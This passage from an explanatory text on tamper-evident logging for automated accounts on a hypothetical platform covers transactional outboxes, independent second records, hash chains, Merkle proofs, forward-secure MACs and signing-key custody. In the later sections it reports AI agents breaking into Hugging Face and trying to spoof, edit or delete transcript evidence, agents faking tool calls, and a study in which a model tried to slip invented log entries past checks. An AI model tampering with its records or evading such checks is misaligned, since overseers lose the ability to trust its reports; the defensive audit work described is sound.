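The entries would have identified Huffman only if he had used a personal login. BetaNews quoted a user who asked how many other Reddit employees had root access to the database, meaning unrestricted control. Someone with root access can usually switch off a trigger, make a change and switch it back on. Many databases also keep a journal of every change for crash recovery. A program that copies the journal to another machine as it grows would pick up the edit even with the trigger off.

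Reddit said it would respond by restricting access. Engadget's *Reddit CEO apologizes for editing users' comments* (2016) reported that Huffman promised to limit his own access to posts, and Silicon Republic's *Reddit to take aggressive stance against ‘toxic’ users after Donald Trump win* reported that engineers would lose some of their power to edit. Restricting access leaves fewer ways to change posts that a log must cover. But someone still has to repair the database when it breaks, and those repairs need log entries too.

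### When the server crashes halfway

An action that takes the normal route can also go unrecorded. The posting service has to publish the ferry reply and record it, and the server may crash between the two steps.

If the service publishes before it writes the log entry, a crash can leave post 77204 in users' feeds with no log entry. A user who missed the ferry because the reply gave the wrong time would find no record that software had written it. Writing the log entry first can leave an entry for a reply that nobody ever saw, if the service crashes before publishing. Such an entry can also occur without a crash, for example when the database rejects the reply because the user has already deleted the question.

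Kodathala's gateway logs its decision before the action takes effect, and by default it leaves another program to carry out the action. An entry marked "allowed" therefore shows only that the gateway permitted the action, which may still have failed or never started.

Retries can cause duplicates. If the database saves the reply but its confirmation gets lost, the posting service may try again. The log may then contain two entries for one post, or the user may get the ferry time twice. Programmers usually avoid this by giving each request a number, so that the database and the log can detect a repeat.

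If a platform has to choose between writing the log entry first and publishing the post first, it should write the entry first. If the post then fails to appear, investigators still have an entry to look up, whereas a post that was never logged may never be noticed. The posting service can record "about to publish" before it acts and "published" or "refused" afterwards. After a crash, a clean-up program checks whether the post for each entry without an outcome is in the database.

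### One transaction for the post and its record

The usual repair is to make publication and recording a single step. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. For the ferry reply, it would work like this:

1. The posting service opens a transaction.
2. It adds post 77204 to the table of posts.
3. It adds the action record to a second table in the same database.
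4. It tells the database to commit, which makes both additions permanent together.

If the server crashes before the commit, the database discards both the post and its record when it restarts, but after the commit both survive a crash. Other users can't see the post until the commit, so it is never public without its record.

An engineer could still alter the record while it is only in the database, so a separate program, the relay, copies new records to the protected log every second or so and marks each one as sent. If the relay crashes after copying a record but before marking it, it copies the record again when it restarts, and the log uses the request number to detect and discard the duplicate. Engineers call this a transactional outbox because the second table holds records waiting to be sent.

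Transactions can also create gaps in the numbering. Some databases assign a sequence number as soon as a program requests one and do not reuse it if the transaction fails. A missing number may then mean only that the database did not save a reply. The protected log should give each record its final number on arrival, so that any later gap needs an explanation.

If the record table stops accepting entries, the automated accounts can't post. This is acceptable because a bot's reply can wait ten minutes. The choice would be harder for a platform that logged every human post the same way, since a fault in the log could stop all its users from posting.

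One transaction cannot easily cover everything a large platform does. Posts and likes may be in different databases, and rolling back a transaction cannot recall a notification that has already reached a phone. For these actions, the platform still needs to write one log entry before the action and a matching one after it.

The transaction does not guarantee that the record is correct, because the database will accept a wrong model version. An engineer who changes the posts table by hand adds no record.

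### A second writer

Catching such errors requires a second writer, a component that the acting system doesn't control and that keeps its own record of the same actions. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a second writer adds, using AI agents that write software. In such an agent, the program around the model, called the harness, carries out the model's commands, returns the results and writes the record of the session.

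The researchers ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, eight modelled on real failures in working systems and six taken from a public benchmark. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs. The researchers repeated all 140 runs with a DeepSeek model and did another 84 in total with GPT-5.5, using three of the harnesses.

The study also audited the code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that only the harness wrote the record in every one. Three frameworks kept an append-only log for audits, but each wrote that log itself. Language models read the code, and two from different companies agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. Neither found a framework whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The study's human reviewers did not recheck that finding.

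The researchers kept a second record, called the ledger, of their own runs. One logger sat between the harness and the model and copied every message. Another recorded each program that started and each file that changed on the computer where the agent worked.

The first test of the ledger used 28 runs of aider, a harness deliberately altered to write false records as it worked. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a paragraph in which the model claimed that every test had passed. Aider's record also had a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but comparing the record with the ledger exposed the falsehood every time. The hash chain was working correctly, since nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

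The falsified runs were the easiest test, because the researchers knew what was false. In a harder test, a script removed, changed or invented one item in each of 115 records, and the checks caught 109 of the altered records without access to the originals. That result overstates how well the method works a little, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions for harmless mismatches after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the checks would have raised false alarms on 37 of the 115 unaltered originals.

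The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence, because the researchers fixed every rule before the first run. The checks caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Careful readers who had only the record did much worse. In an earlier set of 115 records, the best of three AI models noticed 49% of the alterations, and panels of three people noticed 37%.

The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one command at a time. When GPT-5.5 sent several commands in one reply, or a command with a setting SWE-agent did not accept, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the commands nor the rejection. In all, 37 of 412 commands were missing from its records, across 19 of 28 runs.

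SWE-agent had blocked at least 35 of those commands, so most of what its records missed was attempts rather than completed actions. A similar fault on Harbour could hide a model's attempt to send the same private message to three people at once, which the company's safety staff would want to know about. It would not hide a published post.

Other gaps came from the ordering problem. Dai and colleagues found that 14 of 395 unaltered records lacked the last item because the harness had not written it when the run crashed or reached its time limit.

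A second writer in the wrong place can also repeat a falsehood. In one experiment, researchers intercepted the results of failed software tests and changed them to passes before they reached the model or the record, so the log of messages to the model also contained the false results. The logger on the computer exposed all 11 cases because it had recorded the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. On Harbour, the posting service might send an agent a false confirmation that its reply was live. A log of the messages between them would repeat the error, and only the database would show that there was no reply.

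Dai and colleagues studied coding sessions of seven minutes or less, on a much smaller scale than a platform that handles billions of likes. But the platform's task is easier in one respect, because each post already has a number. Dai and colleagues had to match passages of text across five record formats.

### Comparing two logs in both directions

Harbour can use its database log as a second record, as long as the posting service cannot write to that log or switch it off. The example below shows how both logs might record a few seconds of automated activity, with shortened hashes for the replies.

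| Action | Gateway log | Database log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 77204 | b81e…40 | b81e…40 | Match |
| "Nina Walks" likes post 55031 | Present | Present | Match |
| Reply 77209 | 41aa…c2 | 5e07…1d | Different text |
| "Nina Walks" likes post 55040 | Present | Absent | Invented entry |
| "Nina Walks" likes post 55052 | Absent | Present | Missing entry |

Each log has four entries, so comparing totals would reveal nothing wrong. Harbour has to match the entries one by one, in both directions.

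Harbour looks in the gateway log for each change recorded in the database log. The like on post 55052 has no gateway entry, so the gateway log is missing a real action. Perhaps an engineer ran an old version of the welcome script that still had its own database login.

Harbour looks up each gateway log entry in the database log. The like on post 55040 is not there, so the gateway log contains an action that never took effect. An entry can be "invented" in this sense without anyone having lied. The new user may have deleted the photograph just after the gateway wrote its entry, causing the database to reject the like. Harbour would not have found this entry if it had started only from the database log.

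Reply 77209 fails in both directions because its hashes differ. Someone may have changed the wording between the gateway and the database, or the two systems may have stored an accented letter as different bytes. Harbour can tell which happened only if it has kept the exact bytes from both places.

Each entry should count as a match only once. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model their rules and asked it to slip invented passages past the checks. All 35 of its attempts that reused a genuine sentence succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. A stricter version, which limited how often a genuine passage could count, caught all 50 attempts in the next round. Matching by post number, once per post, would stop an invented entry from passing just because it repeats a common reply such as "You're welcome!", which Harbour Assistant might post hundreds of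 times a day.

Timing also causes false alarms. The gateway may record a like just before midnight and the database just after, which puts the two entries in different days' files. Before treating an entry as unmatched, Harbour should wait a few minutes and then check both days' files.

A match confirms only the facts that the two logs recorded independently. The database can confirm the account and the final text of reply 77204. If the database got the model version from the posting service, a match does not confirm the version, and Harbour would need a record from the servers that run the model.

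### Actions that neither log contains

One small team can protect a log's integrity, but its completeness depends on every team that can change what users see. The people who run the log may never hear that the marketing department has kept an old scheduling tool, or that a newly acquired app stores its posts in its own database.

Harbour can find some of these routes by listing every login that can change posts, likes or messages. If a login has made changes but has no matching entries in the gateway log, Harbour should find out who uses it and move that work to the gateway. The list will probably include logins that nobody remembers creating, and Harbour should remove those.

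Test actions can find other gaps. An employee uses each tool to like a test post, then checks both logs for the like. The test needs repeating after software updates, because even a small change, such as a faster way to save likes, can bypass the code that logs them.

Some things that users see are never stored as actions. If a program in the feed system displayed 50 more likes than a post had received, the gateway and database logs would still match, and neither would show the extra likes. A company could do this on purpose, or it could happen by accident, for example if the feed system counted the same likes twice after a restart. To catch it, Harbour would have to compare the number on users' screens with the number of likes in the database.

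## How hash chains and Merkle trees expose later changes

Once Harbour has copied a record into its protected log, any later edit has to leave a trace that a checker can find. The simplest way to arrange this is a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write the chain as

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and Cᵢ is the hash that the log stores with the entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value instead.

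### Changing the second of four entries

Suppose an employee at Harbour tells the "Nina Walks" account to like a friend's post. The log correctly records the trigger as a staff command. A week later, the employee changes the entry to say that the hourly schedule triggered the like. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
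| 1 | Harbour Assistant replies to a question | 9a41…07 | 9a41…07 |
| 2 | "Nina Walks" likes a post; trigger: staff command, later changed to hourly schedule | 3be8…d2 | f209…6c |
| 3 | Harbour Assistant replies to another question | c60f…51 | 84b7…19 |
| 4 | A safety filter deletes a reply | 17d5…ae | 5ce3…f0 |

The employee changed only entry 2, but the correct hashes for entries 3 and 4 changed as well, because C3 depends on C2 and C4 depends on C3. If he leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who recomputes C2 will find that it doesn't match the stored value. If he replaces C2, the mismatch moves to entry 3.

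But he can replace all three hashes. The chain then passes every check because the new hashes are correct for the altered log. Computing hashes is fast and needs no secret, so a longer chain would not slow him down much.

He gets caught only if someone else has kept a copy of C2, C3 or C4 that he can't alter or delete. A copy of C1 wouldn't help, because it covers only the first entry. C4 is the best one to keep because it covers all four entries in 32 bytes, and the last value in a chain of four billion entries would be the same size.

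### Cutting off the end

Deleting entry 4 is easier than editing entry 2 because the remaining three entries still link correctly without any recomputation. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack and note that an intruder would naturally try it, since the newest entries record the break-in. A copy of C3 held elsewhere would not reveal the deletion. The checker needs C4 or a reliable count of how many entries there should be.

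Bindschaedler and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested the Agent Flight Recorder. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the end. The hash chain alone exposed every swap of neighbouring entries, but only nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the final entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. The 90% detection rate for edits and deletions depends on the positions the researchers picked, since the chain leaves only the newest of the 10,000 entries unprotected.

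Adding Merkle trees, described below, raised detection to 100%, with no false alarms. The tampering script must have left the other stored hashes unchanged, since a fully recomputed chain would have passed. The test therefore shows that the software detects tampering when the rest of the chain is not recomputed. If someone rewrote everything, detection would depend on who held the old hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting truncation after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

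### Erasing the key after every entry

An outside copy made at midnight can't reveal changes that an intruder makes at 3 a.m. to entries written at 2 a.m. Forward security narrows this gap by preventing an intruder who steals the current key from using it to forge earlier records.

It relies on a message authentication code, or MAC, which is a short tag computed from some data and a secret key. Only someone with the key can produce the right tag. If a logging machine used one key forever, an intruder who found it could rewrite any entry and give it a valid tag. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, therefore change the key after every entry:

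1. Before the log opens, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key, A1.
2. The logging machine writes entry 1, computes the chain hash C1, and uses A1 to compute a tag for C1.
3. It hashes A1 to get the next key, A2.
4. It erases A1 and keeps no copy, then repeats the process for entry 2 with A2.

An intruder who arrives after entry 4 finds only A5. To change entry 2 and give it a valid tag, he would need A2, and getting A2 from A5 would mean reversing the hash function three times, which nobody knows how to do. The trusted machine kept A1, so it can compute every later key and check every tag. An intruder who arrives after the logging machine has written entry 4 but before it has erased A4 can still forge that one entry.

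Bellare and Yee (2003), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, treat the idea more generally. They use a generator that turns one secret into a long series of keys, designed so that stealing its current state reveals none of the earlier keys. They use those keys in ordinary MACs to protect access logs on machines that someone may break into. Schneier and Kelsey's repeated hashing follows the same pattern. Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining what such a log should guarantee, which is that an intruder can't insert, alter, delete or reorder entries from before the break-in without detection.

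#### Two attacks that still work

A checker who saves time by testing only the last tag can miss a forgery. Suppose the intruder, holding A5, changes entry 2 and recomputes C2, C3 and C4. He then writes a fifth entry and uses A5 to give it a valid tag. The tags on entries 2, 3 and 4 are wrong, but someone who checks only the chain and the tag on entry 5 won't detect the change. Ma and Tsudik call this delayed detection, because the trusted machine would find the forgery later if it received the whole log and tested every tag.

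Truncation can also go undetected. The intruder can delete entries 3 and 4 and leave a log of two entries, both with valid tags. He can't write a new entry 3, because he lacks A3, but the shortened log may look as if nothing happened after entry 2.

Schneier and Kelsey expose truncation by ending each file with a closing record and then destroying the key. An intruder can't forge a closing record at an earlier point, so a truncated file will lack a valid one when it is due to close. Harbour could close a file every hour. It could also write a dummy entry every second, so that a missing entry for 02:14:07, for example, would need explaining. Ma and Tsudik object to logging at a fixed rate because most systems log events as they happen, and a fixed rate would waste their resources. The objection is fair for a medical implant, one of their examples, but one more entry per second would add very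 little load to a platform that already writes thousands.

They fix this by folding all the tags into a single running tag and erasing each separate tag once it has been added. The intruder can't then remove entry 4's contribution, because its separate tag is gone. However, checking any one entry now requires checking all of them. If the log keeps the separate tags for convenience, anyone can combine some of them into a valid tag for a shorter log. Preventing that requires an extended version of the scheme.

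#### What this does for a dishonest company

Unfortunately, forward security does little to stop Harbour's managers from rewriting the log, because it depends on the logging machine erasing its old keys. The managers can keep a copy of A1 on the first day and compute every key from it. In an email that Travis H. quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), John Kelsey similarly cautioned that such logs work only if the machine writes truthful entries in the first place.

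Outsiders can't check the tags without a key that would also let them forge tags. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key signatures instead, so that anyone can verify the log but only the logging machine can add to it. Ma and Tsudik note that an attacker can still delete entries from the end of such a log without being detected.

Forward security is useful against hackers. But to catch the company itself altering the log, outsiders need hashes that the company can't retract and an efficient way to check new versions of the log against them.

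### A tree over eight actions

With a hash chain, proving that an entry is in the log takes a lot of data. To prove that one like is among a billion entries to a user who holds only the latest hash, Harbour has to send her at least a hash for every entry from the like onwards. Crosby and Wallach calculated that for a random event in a log of 80 million, this would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB, compared with about 3 KB for their tree.

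A Merkle tree hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. *Certificate Transparency* (RFC 6962; Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) gives the most widely used rules for building one in a log. It describes a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity, which lets a site's owner discover a certificate issued without permission.

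Suppose Harbour's log contains eight actions, X1 to X8. Each entry has a leaf hash, L1 to L8, at the bottom of the tree. The other hashes are labelled with the numbers of the entries they cover, and R8 is the root.

```
                        R8
              /                    \
           N1-4                    N5-8
         /      \                /      \
      N12        N34          N56        N78
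     /   \      /   \        /   \      /   \
    L1   L2    L3   L4      L5   L6    L7   L8
```

Harbour computes them from the bottom up:

- L1 = H(0x00 ‖ X1), and likewise for the other entries
- N12 = H(0x01 ‖ L1 ‖ L2), and likewise for the other pairs
- N1-4 = H(0x01 ‖ N12 ‖ N34), and N5-8 = H(0x01 ‖ N56 ‖ N78)
- R8 = H(0x01 ‖ N1-4 ‖ N5-8)

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one. They ensure that a leaf hash and an inner hash never come from the same input. Without them, Harbour could join L1 and L2 into one 64-byte block and claim that the block was the first entry in the log. The block's hash would equal N12, so a log of four such meaningless blocks would have the same root as the real log of eight actions.

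The number of entries is rarely a power of two, and designs handle this differently. RFC 6962 puts the largest power of two smaller than the total on the left side of the tree, so a tree of seven entries has four on the left and three on the right. The Flight Recorder prototype instead repeats the last leaf to fill the tree, so a log of entries A, B and C has the same root as a log of A, B, C and C. The repeated sequence number would probably expose the second log, but a tree that gives the two logs different roots is better.

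The design has lasted well. In 2021 the IETF replaced RFC 6962 with *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, which checks consistency with the same technique, according to a comment in the code of Sigsum, an open-source log project. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the public log into the certificates themselves.

### Proving that one like is in the log

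Suppose X3 is the like that "Nina Walks" gave a new user's photograph. The user has a copy of the entry and has obtained R8 from somewhere she trusts. Harbour sends her an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: L4, N12 and N5-8. She then does the following:

1. She hashes the entry herself: L3 = H(0x00 ‖ X3).
2. She adds its neighbour: N34 = H(0x01 ‖ L3 ‖ L4).
3. She adds the other pair on the left: N1-4 = H(0x01 ‖ N12 ‖ N34).
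4. She adds the right half: H(0x01 ‖ N1-4 ‖ N5-8).

The entry's position determines the side on which each hash belongs. If the last result equals R8, the like is the third entry in the log. She has checked this with 96 bytes of proof, without seeing any of the other seven actions.

If Harbour had altered her copy of the entry, say by changing the account to an ordinary user's, L3 would be different, and so would every hash above it. She would have to find replacement hashes that still produced R8, which is as hard as breaking the hash function.

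### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof covers only one version of the log, so checking that today's log still contains yesterday's entries requires a consistency proof.

Suppose a journalist saved the root when the log had six entries. It was R6 = H(0x01 ‖ N1-4 ‖ N56). The log now has eight entries, and she asks Harbour to prove that the first six are unchanged. Harbour sends N1-4, N56 and N78, and she makes two calculations:

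1. For the old log, she computes H(0x01 ‖ N1-4 ‖ N56) and compares it with the R6 she saved.
2. For the new log, she computes N5-8 = H(0x01 ‖ N56 ‖ N78), then H(0x01 ‖ N1-4 ‖ N5-8), and compares the result with R8.

Both calculations use the same N1-4 and N56, which together cover the first six entries. If both results match, the new log contains all the old entries in the same order, followed by two more.

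Now suppose that Harbour changed entry 2 in the meantime. The change gives the left half a new hash, so Harbour must send either the old or the new value of N1-4. The old value produces the right R6 but the wrong R8, and the new value does the reverse. Harbour therefore cannot provide a valid proof, and the journalist can detect this without downloading any entries.

The same request exposes truncation. If Harbour cuts the log from eight entries to six and then adds two different ones, anyone who kept the original R8 can ask for a proof that Harbour can't produce. Log operators therefore publish checkpoints, which are signed statements of the log's size and root at one moment. A checkpoint for six entries issued after one for eight is suspicious in itself.

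All of this depends on somebody checking, but Crosby and Wallach point out that the checks can be random. If auditors test one checkpoint in a hundred and a company issues a single false one, it has a 99% chance of going undetected. If it issues 500, that chance falls below 1%. The auditors also need to see the same log as everyone else, which requires outside witnesses.

### How large the proofs get

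Each extra level doubles the number of entries a tree can hold but adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A proof for a log of n entries therefore needs about log₂(n) hashes, rounded up, and each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 80 million | 27 | 864 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |
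| 1 trillion | 40 | 1,280 bytes |

At a billion actions a day, Harbour would take almost three years to reach a trillion entries, and even then a proof would be shorter than this page. Laurie and colleagues put the maximum length of a consistency proof at one hash more than that of an inclusion proof.

The second row matches the program in *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), which logs AI agents' actions on personal computers in an RFC 6962 tree. Zhang reports proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries and chose a tree over a hash chain because its proofs are smaller. The program does not defend against someone with full control of the computer, who could stop it and rebuild the tree. A social platform has that control over its own servers.

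Crosby and Wallach measured proofs of 3,100 bytes for 80 million events. This is larger than you would expect from the table because their proofs also include the path to the newest entry, and each hash in their tree carries 20 bytes of labels for searching.

### What it cost in 2009

Crosby and Wallach tested their tree on ordinary system messages from 13 servers in their university department. They collected four million events over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times to make 80 million. They ran the test on a single core of a desktop processor and hashed the events with SHA-1, which researchers have since broken.

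The prototype added 1,750 events a second when it signed a new root after each one, and signing took 83% of the time. The paper estimates a rate of 10,500 events a second with signing moved to other processors. When the prototype only inserted events, it reached 38,000 a second. Because a log doesn't need a signature for every event, the paper also proposes signing one root in every 16 under heavy load, which it estimates would allow 17,000 events a second.

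The prototype produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for events among the latest five million, which were in memory, but only 32 a second for events anywhere in the log, because it had to fetch data from a spinning disk. A modern solid-state drive would be much faster, but a platform should still expect to take longer to answer a journalist's question about last year than a user's question about this morning.

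The original messages took up 14.0 GB and the tree added 13.6 GB, roughly doubling the storage. Much of the increase was search labels and other bookkeeping.

### A billion likes a day

The Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, reports newer figures for AI agents, with a median of 48 microseconds per event in the full system, compared with 20 microseconds for plain text logging. The prototype chains the events, builds a Merkle tree over each group of 100, and chains the trees' roots together.

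The figures in the table below were calculated from measurements of the prototype running a synthetic workload on one Apple computer. No platform has reported such figures for real likes.

| | Per event | For a billion likes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log, median time | 20 microseconds | 5.6 hours on one processor core |
| Full system, median time | 48 microseconds | 13.3 hours |
| Including a tree for every 100 events | About 88 microseconds | About 24.5 hours |
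| Also signing a blockchain transaction for every 100 events | About 348 microseconds | About 97 hours |
| Plain log, storage | 272 bytes | 272 GB |
| Full system, storage | 512 bytes | 512 GB |

The median understates the system's processing time. Every hundredth event triggers the building of a tree, which takes about 4 milliseconds or more, but these events are too rare to affect the median. Including them brings the work to slightly more than one core can do in a day. The last row for time also includes signing a transaction that would publish each batch's root on a public blockchain. A platform has no reason to do that ten million times a day, and signing once a second would add very little processing time.

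A billion likes a day averages about 11,600 a second, and the prototype could handle about 11,300, so it would fall behind even if likes arrived at a steady rate. Adding processors alone wouldn't fix this, because each entry in a hash chain needs the hash of the one before. Harbour would have to rewrite the Python prototype in a faster language or split the log into several, perhaps by account number, with one small tree over all their roots. Crosby and Wallach inserted events three times as fast on a much older machine, so this looks like ordinary engineering work. Zhang's program, which also checks permissions and budgets before each action, manages about 400 actions a second, so Harbour would need about 29 copies of it.

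Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed real recordings of a coding agent, and the full system added about 14 microseconds to the median. The recordings contained only 38 events, so this result confirms little beyond the general pattern.

Storage comes to about 187 TB a year before backups. Over half of that is data that a plain log would need anyway.

If the batches are chained, Harbour can show that today's final root follows from yesterday's only by supplying the root of every batch in between. At 100 likes per batch, that means ten million roots, or 320 MB. A single growing tree, as in RFC 6962, needs about a kilobyte for the same proof.

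### Asking for everything one system did

The proofs so far cover either a known entry or the whole log. But the new user who discovers that "Nina Walks" is software will probably want to know what else the account did, and a researcher might want to see every action the welcome service took.

With a plain log, Harbour can't use inclusion proofs to show that a list of likes is complete. It could send 40 likes, each with a valid proof, and leave out a 41st. All 40 proofs would pass, because each one shows only that its own entry is in the log. The researcher could rule out an omission only by downloading and searching the entire log, at 512 GB for each day.

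A verifiable map solves this by giving each system exactly one place in a second tree. Messaging services use such maps for key transparency. When an app looks up a contact's public key, it can check that the server returned the one key listed under that name. Harbour could index its internal systems by name in the same way.

The system's name determines its place in the tree. To find it, the researcher hashes "new-user-welcome" and reads the bits of the hash as directions, with 0 for left and 1 for right. If the hash begins 101, she goes right, left, right, and so on until she reaches the leaf. The leaf contains the number of actions the system has taken and the root of a small Merkle tree over just those actions.

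She then checks Harbour's answer:

1. Harbour sends the leaf, which says that there are 41 actions, with the hashes along the path to the top.
2. She recomputes the map's root and compares it with the one in Harbour's published checkpoint.
3. Harbour sends the 41 actions. She builds their tree and compares its root with the one in the leaf.

If Harbour sends only 40 entries, the roots differ. If it says that the system doesn't exist, it has to prove that the system's place on the map is empty, but an empty leaf there would give the wrong root for the map. Harbour can also prove that a system really has done nothing, which an ordinary log never allows. With 10,000 systems on the map, the path takes about 14 hashes, because Harbour doesn't need to send the hashes of empty branches.

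In a separate study, Crosby and Wallach (2009) describe what they call authenticated dictionaries, in which an untrusted server answers the same kind of question and the data's author supplies the information needed to check its answers. On a social platform, the company is both author and server, so Harbour could put the 41st like in the main log and leave it out of the map, and the researcher's three checks would still pass.

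An auditor therefore has to rebuild the map from the log, adding each entry in order to the right system's list, and compare the resulting root with Harbour's. This means processing the full 512 GB a day, but one auditor can do it for everyone, so each user's own check stays small. If the roots match, the map includes every entry that Harbour logged, but not any that never reached the log.

Harbour would want a second map indexed by account, since the new user knows the name Nina but not "new-user-welcome". For busy systems, it could add the date to the index so that people can check one afternoon's likes without downloading a year of them.

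Harbour could also use Crosby and Wallach's tree to prove that a list is complete, without a separate map. Every hash in the tree has a label showing what kinds of entries lie below it, and the hash above covers the label. In the eight-action log, suppose that the welcome service was responsible for X3 and X6. Harbour would send those two entries, along with the hashes N12, L4, L5 and N78, whose labels show that they cover no entries by the welcome service. The researcher can then rebuild the root and see that no branch is missing. As with the map, an auditor has to check that the labels are right.

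This works best for rare events. When Crosby and Wallach kept only the entries from one of their servers, 1.92% of the four million, the reduced tree took up 2.29% of the original size. Looking up a staff account that posts twice a year would take little computation, but looking up the welcome service would take much more because its likes are scattered across almost every branch. Harbour also has to choose the labels when the log begins. If it labels entries by service and a court later asks about a particular employee, someone will have to read the entire log.

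## Who holds the keys, and what outside witnesses add

Every proof from a Merkle tree ends at a root, and outsiders know that a root is Harbour's only because Harbour signed it. An entry that names the service "public-replies" is stronger evidence if that service signed it with a key that no other program could use. Anyone who relies on these signatures therefore needs to know who holds the keys. Even if nobody steals a key, Harbour can sign two different logs and show them to different people.

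### Four kinds of key

If one key signed everything, a thief who copied it could invent an action and sign the checkpoint covering it. Harbour should therefore give each internal service its own key. Public-replies signs every request it sends to the gateway, and the gateway stores that signature in the action record. The gateway then signs the final text with its own key, because its filters may have changed the draft.

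A separate key signs the log's checkpoints, and the machine that holds it should do nothing else. Outside witnesses countersign the checkpoints with their own keys. On some platforms, users also have keys that sign their posts.

SCITT, an IETF design for logs of signed statements, makes a similar division. Producers sign statements, and a transparency service registers them and issues receipts, according to the summary in a September IETF draft (2026).

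| Key | What its holder could forge alone | What its holder could forge with the log's operator |
|---|---|---|
| One service's key | New actions in that service's name | A false history for that service, in any part of the log whose root no outsider has saved |
| Checkpoint key | Checkpoints for a log with entries missing, or for two conflicting logs, but no service's signature | The holder is already the operator |
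| One witness's key | Nothing useful, because a countersignature needs a signed checkpoint to go with it | A conflicting log that some readers accept, if the rules for witnesses are weak or enough other witnesses help |
| One user's key | Posts and likes in that user's name | The same, with false dates or shown only to some readers |

Dividing the keys protects Harbour from thieves and from individual employees, but the company as a whole still holds the first two kinds of key, so it can invent an action, sign it as the service and sign the checkpoint.

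### Protecting a key from thieves

A hardware security module is a device that creates a key, signs data with it and never releases the key. An intruder on the server attached to the device can't copy the key, but he can use the device to sign false entries until someone locks him out. If the device counts its signatures, Harbour can compare the count with the number of entries in the log. Managers who own the device can still choose what it signs.

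Hundreds of copies of public-replies may run at once, and giving them all the same key would make it easier to steal. Harbour can instead run an issuing program that checks each copy and gives it a new key and a certificate. The certificate expires after an hour, so a thief can use a stolen key for an hour at most. It also identifies the copy, which helps an investigator trace a bad reply to one machine.

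After 3:00, the thief could still sign an entry and backdate it to 2:30. Readers should therefore accept the signature only if a checkpoint from before 3:00 covers the entry. If Harbour itself is under suspicion, an outsider must also have dated the checkpoint.

Threshold signing splits a key into shares so that a minimum number of holders, such as any three of five, must cooperate to sign. The result looks like an ordinary signature. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) suggests FROST, a threshold signing protocol, as one way to reduce the damage from a single stolen key. He adds that its suitability for an organisation depends on how independent the holders are and how they manage and recover their shares.

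Threshold signing works well for the checkpoint key, which may sign only once a minute. If five Harbour managers held the five shares, it would stop a thief from signing checkpoints, but Harbour could still sign them alone. Requiring an outside auditor's share for every signature would prevent that, but the log could halt if the auditor lost the laptop holding the share.

Rotation means replacing a key, either on a schedule or after a suspected theft. Harbour has to keep the old public key available so that people can check old entries, and the log should record when each key came into use and when Harbour stopped trusting it. Some keys take much more work to replace than others. Cirrus' *Manage secrets and rotate keys*, a guide to server software for the network that Bluesky uses, rates replacing an account's signing key as a lot of work because the account's public identity document has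 to change. Replacing the secret that signs login sessions only ends the current sessions.

### What a stolen key does to the log

Suppose that Harbour keeps the public-replies key in a configuration file and a contractor copies it on Monday. Until Thursday he uses it to post 300 replies recommending a client's ferry line. One of his entries might look like this:

| Field | What the entry contains | What happened |
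|---|---|---|
| Service | public-replies | The contractor ran a script on his laptop |
| Model | harbour-large, build 4.2.118 | No model took part |
| Trigger | A user mentioned the account | The contractor typed a command |
| Service signature | Valid | He made it with the copied key |
| Inclusion proof | Valid | The entry really is in the log |

Every check passes, because a valid signature shows only that someone used the key.

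The theft also casts doubt on the genuine entries. If the real service posted 90,000 replies in the same three days, the signatures don't distinguish those replies from the contractor's 300. A user defamed by a genuine reply may now be told that the contractor probably wrote it. If Harbour can't tell when he copied the key, replies from before Monday are in doubt too.

A shared key causes the same problem as a stolen one. If engineers save time by giving public-replies and new-user-welcome the same key, either program can sign as the other, so a signature no longer shows which one acted. Harbour would have to check other records, such as which network address the gateway logged or whether the servers that run the model received a matching request.

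### An agent without signing keys

An AI agent is a poor place to keep a signing key, because anyone who can send the agent text may be able to influence how it uses the key. The agent may also interfere with its own records. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found that agents had tried to spoof, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts, and Brömme reports that a few demonstrations of faking tool calls succeeded.

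Kodathala's aiAuthZ, from July 2026, moves the keys to a gateway on a separate machine for which the agent has no login. A request goes through these steps:

1. The user's software computes a tag for each message with a secret key. The tag covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a random number that works only once.
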